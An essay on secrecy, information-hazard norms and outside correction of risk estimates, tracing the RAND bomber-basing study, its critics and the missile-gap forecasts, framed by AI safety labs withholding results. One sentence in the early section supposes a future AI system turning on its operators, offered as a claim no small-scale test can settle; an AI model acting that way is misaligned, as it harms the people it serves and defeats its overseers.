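# Secrecy, infohazard norms and the outside checking of AI safety reasoning

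## Secrecy, information hazards and the checking of arguments

People who study catastrophic dangers often keep part of their reasoning from the public. During the Cold War, the US government classified much of the analysis behind its nuclear strategy, and critics of the strategists objected that nobody outside the system could correct them. Some work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) is now subject to similar limits. Research groups keep results internal, circles of researchers follow rules about which ideas to discuss publicly, and AI companies cut passages from the safety reports they publish. They usually do this because someone could use the information, such as a weapon design or a way around an AI system's safeguards, to do serious damage. But these limits also mean that fewer people are in a position to notice a mistake.

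That loss matters because most fields rely heavily on outside correction, in which someone who neither made a claim nor depends on those who did finds an error in it. How much a field loses by giving up some of this correction depends on what else could expose its errors.

### Forecasts without a track record

Weather forecasters can check their predictions the next day, but nobody can check the probability of a large nuclear war or an AI catastrophe against past cases. No war has been fought with large nuclear arsenals on both sides, and no AI system has caused a global catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, treats this as normal in risk management, where experts have to derive rough, contested probabilities from qualitative judgement and decision-makers have nothing better to use.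 That seems right, but it leaves criticism from other people as almost the only test of the estimates.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the point into a formula. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance, the figure holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the soundness of the argument. Then:

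P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expert gives only P(X | A), the probability of disaster if the argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion. If a reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it does, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure. Nearly all of the risk then comes from the possibility that the expert made a mistake, so looking for mistakes improves the estimate more than any refinement of the calculation would.

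An expert's argument may be flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model that estimates journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite a random sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of the statistical results were wrong, largely because of rounding and copying errors.

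Their main case comes from particle physics. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Dar and colleagues put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation, reasoning that cosmic rays have always produced collisions of this kind in space without destroying the stars. The argument took about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. It did overlook that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, which makes survival weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw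 turned out to be harmless. Still, it had gone uncorrected for years in a published argument about a risk to the whole planet, which shows that corrections can be slow even without secrecy.

Events sometimes expose an error immediately. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues recommend a less dangerous check of the same kind, which is to test whether a risk estimate also correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents. There may be no conclusive small-scale test of a theory of nuclear deterrence, or of an argument that a future AI system would not turn on its operators.

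The formula matters mainly when the claimed probability is tiny, as its inventors acknowledge. If an expert says 10%, the possibility of a flaw hardly changes the figure, and may lower it as easily as raise it. According to *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny, so the formula matters most for documents that conclude that a danger is negligible. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this point to courts that have to judge such documents, arguing that the upper limit on the risk of running a large collider is mostly the chance that the safety assessment is wrong. Alarming estimates need critics for a different reason. They rest almost entirely on judgement, and Ord and colleagues point out that wanting a particular answer biases protesters towards finding danger just as it biases advocates towards finding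 safety.

### What people withhold, and from whom

Withholding comes in degrees, as the collider case illustrates. If the physicists had withheld only their data, such as the measured rates of cosmic-ray collisions, an outsider could still have followed the steps and seen the gap. If they had also withheld the method and published only the bound, Tegmark and Bostrom could have doubted the number but not corrected the argument. If they had published only the conclusion that the machine was safe, nobody could have compared their figure with another. An organisation can also withhold its conclusion, so that outsiders see a decision but no grounds for it, or hide the existence of the work, so that nobody knows there is anything to ask for.

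It also matters whether a secret is kept from a hostile state, a commercial rival, the public, the legislature, or a colleague in the next building. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, collected the advice that circulates among researchers on risk. The alternatives to silence in that collection include releasing part of a finding and showing all of it to a few chosen people. A secret kept from an enemy can still be shared with some critics, although the simplest way to keep it from the enemy is to tell almost nobody.

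Governments use classification to restrict information by law to people they have authorised. In the United States it has two legal bases, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a handbook written with Department of Energy classifiers in mind. Presidential executive orders cover national-security information in general, and the Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear information, which it calls Restricted Data. To read any of it, a person needs a clearance, which is official permission to see information of a given level or kind, and also a "need to know", so cleared scientists in different groups may be unable to discuss a problem fully with each other. A citizen can sue for a document under the Freedom of Information Act, but judges defer heavily to the agencies. As of 1986 no federal appeals court had upheld, on the merits, a ruling that rejected an agency's claim of classification,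 and Quist calls a 1995 decision that did so unique. He accepts that governments must keep some secrets, but he also describes how officials use them in argument, saying that others would agree if they knew what the officials know, which outsiders cannot test.

### The case for withholding

The vocabulary for discussing dangerous knowledge comes largely from Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*. He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". His typology is long, and a few of its entries do most of the work in debates about security:

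- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon.
- An idea hazard needs no specifics. Once a capable physicist has heard that fission could drive a bomb, the details may follow, and a demonstration that something is possible can be enough to set others to work.
- An attention hazard can arise from facts already in print. An attacker faces a huge search through possible methods, and a defender who publishes a careful list of the worst vulnerabilities has done the search for him.
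- An enemy hazard is the plain military case, in which an adversary grows stronger by learning what we know.

The attention hazard is especially awkward for safety research, because better research produces findings that are more useful to someone who wants to cause the harm. Suppression can draw attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. It is hard to say how often this happens, because successful suppression goes unnoticed. Nonlinear's summary notes that the same ten or so examples keep coming up.

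Another argument for secrecy concerns relations between states. In *The Limits of Transparency*, a review of a book by Kristin Lord, Aftergood (2006) reports her warning that openness about military strength can reveal a weak state's vulnerability and encourage a strong one to attack. Secrecy can also be voluntary. Early in 1940 a few American scientists began to withhold results on nuclear fission for fear of helping Nazi Germany build an atomic weapon, and Quist reports that the practice was well established by the middle of that year. Some AI safety researchers have since written comparable rules for themselves.

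Disclosure is also hard to undo, so it matters who gets to decide. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several well-meaning people who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous result. Each honestly estimates whether publication would do more good than harm, with some random error. If publication is in fact harmful, it still happens as soon as one person's estimate is too optimistic by a large enough margin. With N people, each of whom has a probability p of making that mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation), a single person publishes about 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one publishes is about half. The group's average estimate would tend to be good,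 as in Condorcet's jury theorem for groups whose errors are uncorrelated, but the most optimistic member's estimate determines whether publication happens.

Their historical example is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how it worked, and each had chosen to keep the mechanism secret. The staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, pieced it together and decided to print it. They thought secrecy let a small elite set nuclear policy without scrutiny, and that this outweighed the help the article might give to countries seeking the weapon. A US district court forbade publication, but the article eventually came out.

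Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone, enough that the group no longer leans towards action. They can pool their reasoning, discount their own estimate on the assumption that it is the highest in the group, or defer to a vote while continuing to disagree. Pooling is a problem when the dispute is about whether to share information, because it can require sharing that information.

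*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* concedes that it is not clear the principle would have done net good historically, since mavericks began much of what people now count as progress. It discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with security clearance would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replies that loyalty, the habit of conformity and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back, and that another norm of deference only holds them back further. A commenter under the post suggested a compromise: "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally."

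Bostrom and colleagues apply the unilateralist's curse equally to situations in which any one person can block a step, though this half of the model is less noticed. In those situations the most pessimistic member decides. A research group that releases a paper only when every reviewer agrees is in this position, so its rule replaces a bias towards releasing too much with a bias towards releasing too little.

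Bostrom's definition of information hazards covers only true information, which creates another difficulty. Someone who withholds a finding as hazardous has already assumed that it is correct, and has kept it from the people most likely to find a mistake.

### The case against

*The Weapon of Openness* (1989), a short essay by Arthur Kantrowitz, is the best-known attack on secrecy in technical work. Kantrowitz was a professor of engineering at Dartmouth and had chaired the Avco-Everett Research Laboratory. The title comes from the physicist Niels Bohr's remark that openness is the best weapon of a democracy. The essay is about the long peacetime rivalry between states in military technology. Kantrowitz did not object to surprise in war, or to secrets such as submarine positions.

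His central distinction is between ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, and cherished errors, which someone powerful has reason to protect for prestige, politics or money. Correcting a cherished error takes a fight, which in open science happens in meetings and journals, before an audience with no stake in the project. In a secret project, he wrote, the fight "almost inevitably becomes a political battle", conducted in technical language and won by whoever has more standing. An insider with the better argument cannot bring in an outside expert to support it.

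Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts. He quoted President Reagan's 1982 executive order on classification, which forbade officials to classify information to hide crimes, inefficiency or mistakes, or to spare an agency embarrassment. He read these prohibitions as a list of what people actually use secrecy for. In his account, this misuse spreads as colleagues see that it works and that nobody is punished for it.

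Kantrowitz proposed a modest remedy of small, unclassified research programmes on the same questions as the secret ones, run by people with no access to the secrets. In the dispute over the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a shield against missiles, he accepted that the government must guard the design of any particular decoy warhead. But he thought the science of telling decoys from warheads should be public, because otherwise people could only watch rival authorities interpret secret information. His neatest evidence came from cryptography, where a former director of the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, had objected that a handful of academic mathematicians might alert other countries to weaknesses in their codes. Kantrowitz asked why America's secret services would not miss such weaknesses too, if a few researchers working openly could find what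 those countries' secret services had missed.

The essay otherwise has few cases. Its historical claim, that technology grew fastest in the most open societies, rests on a correlation that many other things could explain. Kantrowitz also admits that researchers like himself start with a strong bias towards openness. Quist, who was not arguing for openness, supplies some of the missing detail. He writes that scientists in classified fields communicate mostly through written reports and lose much of the informal talk in which colleagues catch each other's mistakes. He also reports the view that a 1946 decision to release wartime results significantly increased the American lead in microwave electronics and computing.

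But some secret projects have succeeded. Quist describes many wartime programmes as outstandingly successful, including some run under very stringent secrecy. They were part of a wider effort that included radar and the proximity fuse. The atomic bomb is another example. The National Security Agency probably knew of differential cryptanalysis, a powerful method of breaking ciphers, years before academics published it. Kantrowitz's answer to the wartime cases was that a new organisation, staffed in an emergency by people used to open science, can use secrecy well for a short time before it starts to decline.

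So his argument depends on secrecy doing more damage the longer it lasts, and the evidence for that is poor. Several agencies and defence contractors have worked in secret for decades, and it isn't obvious that they did worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Their budgets also grew, which might hide a decline, and secrecy hides failures. The historian Peter Galison suggests in *Removing Knowledge* that the classified world may be larger than the open one, which would leave outsiders poorly placed to judge its record. If the harm from secrecy stays roughly constant, a government or laboratory can reasonably accept it for as long as the danger of disclosure is large enough.

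Private companies raise a similar doubt, since many develop products in secret and thrive. Customers eventually find out whether a product works, but they do not find out in the same way whether a claim that it will never cause a rare disaster is true. So even if Kantrowitz is wrong about decay, his point about cherished errors still holds, because it requires only secrecy and an error that somebody powerful would rather not admit.

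Bostrom is less opposed to openness than his typology suggests. He quotes Kantrowitz with some sympathy, says that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and holds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it. The typology was not meant to weigh the harms of knowledge against the benefits.

### An invented example

Showing a confidential safety argument to more people raises both the chance that someone finds an error and the chance that someone leaks the document. As a made-up example, suppose that the argument contains one serious error, and that each reader has a 10% chance of spotting it and a 1% chance of leaking the document, with readers acting independently. With n readers, the chance that somebody spots the error is 1 − (1 − 0.1)^n, and the chance of a leak is 1 − (1 − 0.01)^n. Both follow the formula of the unilateralist's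 curse, because one person is enough in each case.

| Readers | Chance that someone spots the error | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% |
| 25 | 93% | 22% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 39.5% |

From the 26th reader onwards, each new reader adds more to the chance of a leak than to the chance of a correction. The best number of readers depends on the relative harm of a leak and a missed error. If missing the error would be ten times as bad as a leak, adding readers is worthwhile up to the 49th. If a leak would be ten times as bad as missing the error, the expected harm from the first reader equals the expected benefit, and the second reader does more harm than good on average. People who disagree about secrecy may agree on every probability in the table and differ only on the relative harm.

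The example assumes that readers find the error independently, which is usually false when the author picks them. Authors tend to choose people they trust, who trained in the same places and accept the same starting points. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that the error lies in an assumption all the chosen readers share, in which case none of them will see it. If it lies elsewhere, each has a 20% chance of spotting it. The average reader still has a 10% chance overall, but five such readers now find the error 34% of the time instead of 41%. Fifty find it about 50% of the time, and adding more cannot raise their chance above that. Adding one stranger who does not share the assumption, and who has the original 10% chance, would raise it to 55%.

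Readers who owe their jobs to the author may also see an error and keep quiet. Trusted readers probably leak less, which is why authors choose them, but their familiarity with the author also makes them weaker critics.

Ord and colleagues suggest ways to recover some independence. Other people can replicate the calculation separately. A second argument based on a different theory can still hold if the first fails. Assessors can also split into a "blue" team that tries to judge the risk objectively and a "red" team that tries to demonstrate the risk, and the two can attack each other's work. None of these strictly requires publication, but all require someone who is free to disagree.

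### Four questions for each case

Both sides of the argument make claims about what happens when people withhold reasoning, so it makes sense to ask the same questions about particular nuclear and AI cases.

1. What did the holders withhold, and why? A missing data table and a missing conclusion are different losses, and the stated reason may be danger, competition or the avoidance of embarrassment.
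2. Who could still check the reasoning? The number of readers counts for less than their independence, and a cleared or contracted expert may be able to find an error without being able to tell anyone.
3. Which errors came to light, who found them, and how late? The collider argument was public and still kept its flaw for years, so a long delay does not by itself convict secrecy. It has to be an error that the withheld material would have helped an outsider to find.
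4. What harm could disclosure have done? Researchers at the RAND Corporation proposed a strict test for this, which Aftergood (2011), in *RAND*, summarises. Secrecy must actually reduce what reaches the adversary, the information must change what the adversary knows, that knowledge must change a decision, and the decision must do damage. Only when all four hold is there any case for classifying, and then only if the damage exceeds the costs of classification, which in their view are never zero.

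## Classified nuclear strategy and its critics, 1954 to 1968

In the 1950s much American thinking about nuclear war came from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California. According to American Heritage's *Scientists At War*, General Henry Arnold, the wartime commander of the US Army Air Forces, feared that the scientists who had helped him would return to universities and industry after the Second World War. In 1945 he promised ten million dollars of leftover research money to a new group inside the Douglas Aircraft Company. He had ruled out a university because the work needed classified information, and the civil service because it paid too little. The group became an independent nonprofit in 1948, still under contract to the Air Force.

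RAND's analysts had a good deal of freedom. They taught no classes, took no direct orders from officers and argued across disciplines, but secrecy divided them even inside the building. An electronic door separated the physicists from everyone else, and many of the economists and social scientists thought this secrecy harmed scholarship. When the physicist Ernst Plesset began a study of the hydrogen bomb in December 1951, he chose three colleagues to work with him, and other physicists did calculations for him without knowing the project existed. The four worked out that 55 bombs of twenty megatons each would wipe out the fifty largest Soviet cities and kill 35 million people. One of them, Jim Lipp, could not bear the work and left after three weeks. Plesset then briefed the secretaries of defense and state.

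### The basing study

RAND's best-known classified work began in the summer of 1951, when Air Force headquarters staff asked how well the service's bombers would survive an atomic attack. Albert Wohlstetter, a logician by training, led the team. The full report, *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, April 1954), compared ways of basing the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the force that would attack the Soviet Union in a war.

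The plan they started from relied on about 1,600 medium-range B-47 jets, some of them built for reconnaissance. In peacetime, most of the force would be stationed at 30 bases in the United States. In wartime, the medium bombers would fly to about 70 bases overseas. Roughly half of these would launch attacks, and the rest would serve as stopping points. The bombers needed the overseas bases because targets in the Soviet industrial heartland were between 3,300 and more than 6,000 nautical miles from the bases in the United States, and a B-47 could reach a target only about 1,750 nautical miles away and return without refuelling.

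The team judged each possible system by four distances:

- The distance from base to target determines how much fuel and how many tanker aircraft a mission needs. The cost of a bomber that can cover it without refuelling rises faster and faster, and the larger aircraft is also easier to shoot down.
- The distance to the best points of entry into Soviet airspace affects how many bombers enemy fighters destroy.
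- The distance from the source of supplies affects the cost of running the base.
- The distance from Soviet airfields affects how many bombers the enemy can destroy on the ground.

Moving a base closer to the target shortens the bombers' flight but makes the base easier to attack. Wohlstetter and colleagues compared the systems in a war in which the Soviet Union attacked the bases while Strategic Air Command was carrying out its own mission. Under the old plan, they expected most of the force to suffer serious damage on the ground. Extra defences at the overseas bases would help, but these bases would remain more vulnerable than any in the United States. Bombers based in the United States and refuelled only in the air would be safer, but the tankers would cost so much that the Air Force could afford a much smaller striking force.

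RAND's analysts recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas airfields only to refuel them on the ground. Each bomber would then spend only a small fraction of its time within easy reach of Soviet attack. This system could destroy more than any other they compared, and it needed only moderate changes to the bases already planned. The Air Force was moving towards it before the full report appeared, but RAND had been briefing officers on the results since 1953, so it is hard to say how much of the change the study caused.

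Several people could check this work, but all of them worked for RAND or the Air Force. A second RAND team, led by R. L. Belzer, independently confirmed the findings about bombers in the United States. An Air Force committee reviewed the study in September 1953. Officers whose plans the study criticised attended briefings on it and had good reason to look for mistakes.

The restrictions on a follow-up RAND report, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956), show how little outsiders could see. Only authorised people and agencies could have it, and they could not quote it or pass it on. RAND also kept it from the agencies that published abstracts, so outsiders could not learn of it from their catalogues. The report proposed some fifty measures to protect the bombers, at about 5% of planned spending on SAC and its defence.

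### What reached the public

*The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter 1958) first brought the argument to the general public, and *Foreign Affairs* printed a version in January 1959. Wohlstetter attacked the widespread belief that two countries with nuclear weapons automatically deter each other. He thought this belief confused the weapons a country has before an attack with those it would have left afterwards. To deter an attack, a country needs to be able to strike back after being hit.

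He described six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear. It must run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's first blow, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory with enough fuel, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters. A weapon that does well at one hurdle may fail at another. The Polaris submarine, for example, was hard to find but also hard to send orders to, and its small missiles carried fewer devices for confusing defences.

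A reader could check some of Wohlstetter's corrections of other writers. Many people thought that a third of the Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) bombers were in the air at any moment. Wohlstetter cited Senate hearings from 1956, which gave a figure of 31 flying hours per aircraft per month, or about 4% of the time. The journalist Joseph Alsop had argued that a surprise attack would fail because the Soviet Union would have to hit at least 400 SAC bases in NATO countries almost simultaneously. Wohlstetter replied, citing the *New York Times*, that the number of bases was more than ten times too high.

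Wohlstetter gave other figures without showing how he calculated them. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that it would be folly for a country with ten thousand missiles to attack one that had ten old bombers carrying hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter answered that if the ten bombers stood at separate points in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving. He said that this allowed for missiles that failed or missed, but he did not give the rates. If the attacker sends a thousand missiles at each bomber and each missile succeeds or fails independently, that figure implies that every missile has about a 1.4% chance of destroying its target. But in 1959 an outsider had no good way of telling whether 1.4% was right for a Soviet missile, and if the true figure were 0.1%, each bomber would survive more than a third of the time.

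Wohlstetter called secrecy a serious obstacle to widespread rational judgement, though he thought public information was enough for some of the main conclusions about the early 1960s. He told his readers that the Air Force had decided early in the 1950s to bring many bombers home and use overseas bases mostly for refuelling. His notes cite books, magazines and a public RAND report on civil defence, but not the basing study.

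### The critics

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had also been a scientist and a civil servant, made the complaint about secrecy most directly. In *Science and Government* (1961), he argued that in advanced societies a handful of men make the most important choices in secret, without first-hand knowledge of what those choices depend on. His main example was from 1942, when Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated that British bombers could destroy half the houses in Germany's larger towns within eighteen months. Henry Tizard, another government scientist, thought the estimate was five times too high, and the physicist P. M. S. Blackett thought it was six times too high. According to Snow, the postwar damage survey showed it was ten times too high.

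Two qualified people with access to the secret had therefore found the error in time, but the government went ahead with the bombing. Snow complained that they could not appeal to anyone outside. Kantrowitz later made a similar argument, that in secret projects a scientific dispute turns into a political one. Snow wanted more scientists throughout government and warned against giving any one of them the power that Lindemann had held. He did not conclude that governments should publish such calculations.

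Blackett's complaint was mostly about method. He had helped to found operational research, the wartime use of science to improve military tactics, and he knew what it needed to work. When British aircraft were sinking few German submarines, he and his colleagues studied the combat records. Crews set their depth charges to explode a hundred feet down, because the average submarine had time to dive that far. But a submarine that deep was nearly impossible to locate, so the charges would do more good if set for submarines that the aircraft had surprised near the surface. The scientists recommended twenty-five feet, and the results improved so much that captured German crews thought the British had a new explosive.

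In "Critique of Some Contemporary Defence Thinking" (*Encounter*, 1961), Blackett objected that the new strategists claimed the authority of operational research without any records of nuclear war to analyse. He also thought they made a surprise attack look too attractive, because a Soviet leader would need to be nearly certain of destroying the American force before risking it. Neither objection has much to do with secrecy, since RAND's classified material included no records of nuclear war either.

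Anatol Rapoport, who had done mathematical work on game theory, objected to the strategists' methods and values. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), he argued that it makes sense to speak of the probability of an event only when similar events have happened many times, so a strategist who multiplies a probability of nuclear war by a number of deaths is presenting an opinion as a calculation. His deeper objection was that strategists take their government's goals as given and work out how to achieve them, without asking whether any goal could justify the killing. Publishing all of RAND's work would not have answered this objection.

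In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, published in *Dissent* in January 1964, the political scientist Philip Green examined the strategists' work one writer at a time. He began with Herman Kahn, a RAND analyst who had argued that the United States could survive a nuclear war if it prepared for one. Green complained that Kahn gave almost no sources, so nobody could repeat his analysis, and that his figures for deaths in a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million. He also quoted Kahn's admission that his team had not looked at how the effects of an attack would interact. Kahn was confident that a country could handle radioactivity, physical destruction or mass casualties if each occurred alone, but he had some doubts about handling all of them together, which any real war would require.

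Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND, got a more respectful hearing. In one of his experiments, two people separately divided $100 into two piles, one for each of them, and kept the money only if their divisions matched. Most chose an even split. Schelling took this as evidence that rivals can reach an understanding without talking when one solution stands out, and he thought the line between using and not using nuclear weapons might stand out in the same way. Green replied that the players came from the same culture, had little at stake and did not dislike each other. In similar experiments, the psychologist Morton Deutsch had provoked something like real hostility and reached the opposite conclusion.

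Green charged that the strategists presented a political position as a scientific finding. He thought this narrowed public debate by making people who preferred disarmament look ignorant. He said little about secrecy, and thought any competent intellectual could follow the discussion of strategy "with the exception of classified material". One footnote, however, recommends a fuller bibliography held at a naval weapons station and regrets its restricted distribution. He expanded the argument into a book, *Deadly Logic*, in 1966.

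Taken together, the critics complained less about secrecy than their reputation suggests. Snow is the exception, and his evidence came from Britain in 1942.

### The replies

Hedley Bull, a scholar of international relations, answered the critics in "Strategic Studies and Its Critics", published in *World Politics* in 1968. He replied to the charge that strategists take military force for granted by arguing that force is a fact of a world of separate states, and that someone has to think about it. He did not accept that strategists were less moral than other people. He took more seriously the complaint that their work was false science. He had once joked that the rational leader in strategic theory resembles a very subtle university professor, and in 1966 he had attacked the claims made for scientific method in the study of international politics.

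Bull's defence answers some of the charges better than others. If a strategist's reasoning is good, it does not matter much that he has made it look more scientific than it is. Schelling's idea that some boundaries stand out is worth considering whatever the experiment proved. But Kahn's claim that a country could recover from nuclear war depends on his numbers, so it matters that their sources are missing.

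Wohlstetter replied several times. In 1963 he complained that the scientists at the first Pugwash conference, a meeting on nuclear dangers, had presented themselves as authorities although none, as far as he knew, had made an empirical study of likely operations in a nuclear war. Green retorted that using computers did not make Kahn's work any more empirical than the views of the philosopher Bertrand Russell. Both had a point. RAND had studied real things such as aircraft ranges, construction costs and warning times. But Wohlstetter could not give critics the basing study, which was the best evidence for his claim, so in this case secrecy hid the strategists' best work along with its faults. Green was judging RAND partly by a much weaker civil defence report.

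Wohlstetter answered the complaint about values by saying that people who saw only extreme choices had given up on thinking. According to *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009), a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and his wife Roberta, he rejected both "Destroy the Russians or they'll destroy us" and "Disarm or face world annihilation". The same year he wrote to the *New York Review of Books* to answer an attack titled "The Megadeath Intellectuals".

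Strategists also argued with each other in print. Kahn, Schelling and several others published books, and academic journals carried articles for and against them. After *The Delicate Balance of Terror* appeared, an Air Force general objected to its treatment of overseas bases. Wohlstetter replied in *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, that he thought the bases indispensable and had discussed only one of their uses. But Schelling (1960) remarked that novelists had so far been more explicit in public than analysts about how a war might start by accident.

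### What it took to find the errors

Readers without a security clearance could find many of the faults that critics pointed out. Kahn's missing sources, his range of casualty figures and the weakness of Schelling's experiment were all visible in published work. The errors that Wohlstetter found in the press, such as the claim that bombers were always in the air, were also visible there, though only someone interested in the question would have looked at the Senate hearings.

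One critic, Blackett, made an error that clearly did depend on secret information. In a 1956 book on atomic weapons, he considered whether the authorities might be keeping secret a fact so important that it would make public judgement worthless, and decided that it was fairly safe to disregard this possibility. A few pages later he doubted a correct report that the United States had found a way to make hydrogen bombs small enough for an intercontinental missile.

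The mistake mattered because early missiles were inaccurate. An atomic bomb that landed two miles from an airfield might leave the bombers intact, but a hydrogen bomb could destroy them from that distance. Blackett's estimate of how well bombers would survive a missile attack therefore depended on a warhead that he thought unlikely to exist. RAND's analysts had known since about the end of 1951 that the hydrogen bomb was probably feasible. In February 1954 Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) concluded in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that none of the defences planned or recommended for SAC in the 1950s would work against an intercontinental missile, and that the Soviet Union might have one by the end of the decade. They marked the paper "For RAND Use Only". Despite his Nobel Prize and years of wartime experience, Blackett went wrong on a question that a much less distinguished person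 with access to classified information could have answered. Wohlstetter could point out the error in print two years later, once the warhead's existence was widely known.

A third group of errors came from assumptions that analysts and officials shared, and access to secrets helped little with these. Plesset and the colleagues who finished the hydrogen bomb study with him agreed, with hardly any discussion, that the United States had to build the weapon. Most people around them assumed that the Soviet Union was directing the war in Korea and would build such a bomb if it could.

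RAND's secret 1956 report described a similar failure. Some official war games, including ones played at the highest level, had reassured their players that the United States could hit back hard after a Soviet attack. But the organisers had usually fixed in advance how much warning the Americans would get. They had also sent the Soviet bombers into the strongest American defences instead of around them. People inside the system found the error, since an outsider could not have known how the games worked. They found it by asking what a sensible enemy would do, a question that people without clearance could also have asked.

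RAND's other example was Pearl Harbor. Eleven days before the attack, American officers with access to secret intelligence about Japan met to discuss whether the Japanese would soon "cut loose". They concluded that the risks would be too great for Japan. They also remarked that they knew a great deal that the Japanese didn't realize they knew. Japan's leaders had been debating whether their chances were 60-40 or 40-60, and they attacked even though most of them thought the odds were against them.

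RAND used this story to show that enemies take risks, and Wohlstetter made a similar argument about the Soviet Union, noting that it had recovered from more than 20 million deaths in the Second World War. But the story also counts against confident claims about what any enemy will do, including the claim that a Soviet leader would attack if the calculations favored it. Blackett and Wohlstetter disagreed most about how Soviet leaders thought, which no classified report on airfields could settle.

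Secrecy determined who had to listen to critics. Green and Rapoport pointed out the shared assumptions in published work, but officials were free to ignore them. In February 1965, about a year after Green's article, the secretary of defense gave Wohlstetter the department's highest honour. The award alone does not prove that officials were wrong to prefer him, but it suggests that publishing more would not have been enough to make them take the critics seriously, because the critics had no place in the decision. Critics can be ignored in open debate too, so classification is not solely to blame.

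### What publication could have harmed

The Air Force had a good reason to keep parts of the basing work secret. RAND reported in 1956 that the warning system around the United States had large gaps and that many SAC units would get little or no warning. It recommended extending radar coverage to the south. Publishing this would have shown a Soviet planner where to send his bombers. Soviet spies or planners might have found the gap themselves, but publication would have made it easier.

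The case for keeping the reasoning secret is weaker. Neither the method of comparing bases by four distances nor the distinction between striking first and striking second contained any secrets. RAND could probably have published both in 1954 with invented numbers, and outsiders could then have tested the logic against their own assumptions. The finding that much of SAC might not survive an attack is harder to judge, because publishing it might have tempted an enemy while the Air Force was still fixing the problem. But RAND's analysis assumed a sensible enemy who would look for such weaknesses, and the better the enemy was at finding them, the less protection secrecy gave.

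By the time Wohlstetter published, the Air Force had already started to bring the bombers home, and its supporters welcomed the article. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an Air & Space Forces Magazine commentary that borrowed his title, agreed that what counts is the force left after an attack and argued that American strength must therefore be "overwhelming". In the 1956 report, RAND had said that its study had nothing to contribute on whether the country needed more bombers or fewer. A reader of the commentary could not see that report, and might have thought that RAND's research supported a larger bomber force.

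## The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

Unlike the dispute between Blackett and Wohlstetter over how Soviet leaders thought, the argument over Soviet missiles could be settled by counting them in good enough photographs. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and that autumn it put the first artificial satellites into orbit. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union would soon have far more ICBMs than the United States. Politicians, generals and journalists argued for four years about this "missile gap", which did not exist. Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*, a secret history for the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), compared the government's forecasts with a later count. In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers.

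### Forecasts without a launch site

The official forecasts came in National Intelligence Estimates, top-secret papers for the president and his senior officials. The CIA wrote them with the intelligence staffs of the State Department, the armed services and the Joint Staff. An agency that disagreed could put its own figure in a footnote.

In *The Soviet ICBM Program*, an estimate from December 1957, the CIA and its partners judged that the Soviet Union could have its first ten ICBMs between mid-1958 and mid-1959, a hundred about a year later, and five hundred two or at most three years after the first ten. They gave similar figures in August 1958 in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has since published. But they explained in a footnote that they had "selected arbitrarily" the numbers one hundred and five hundred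 to give some idea of what Soviet industry could manage. They were not predicting how many missiles the Soviet Union would build, but someone who heard only "five hundred by 1961" would not have known that.

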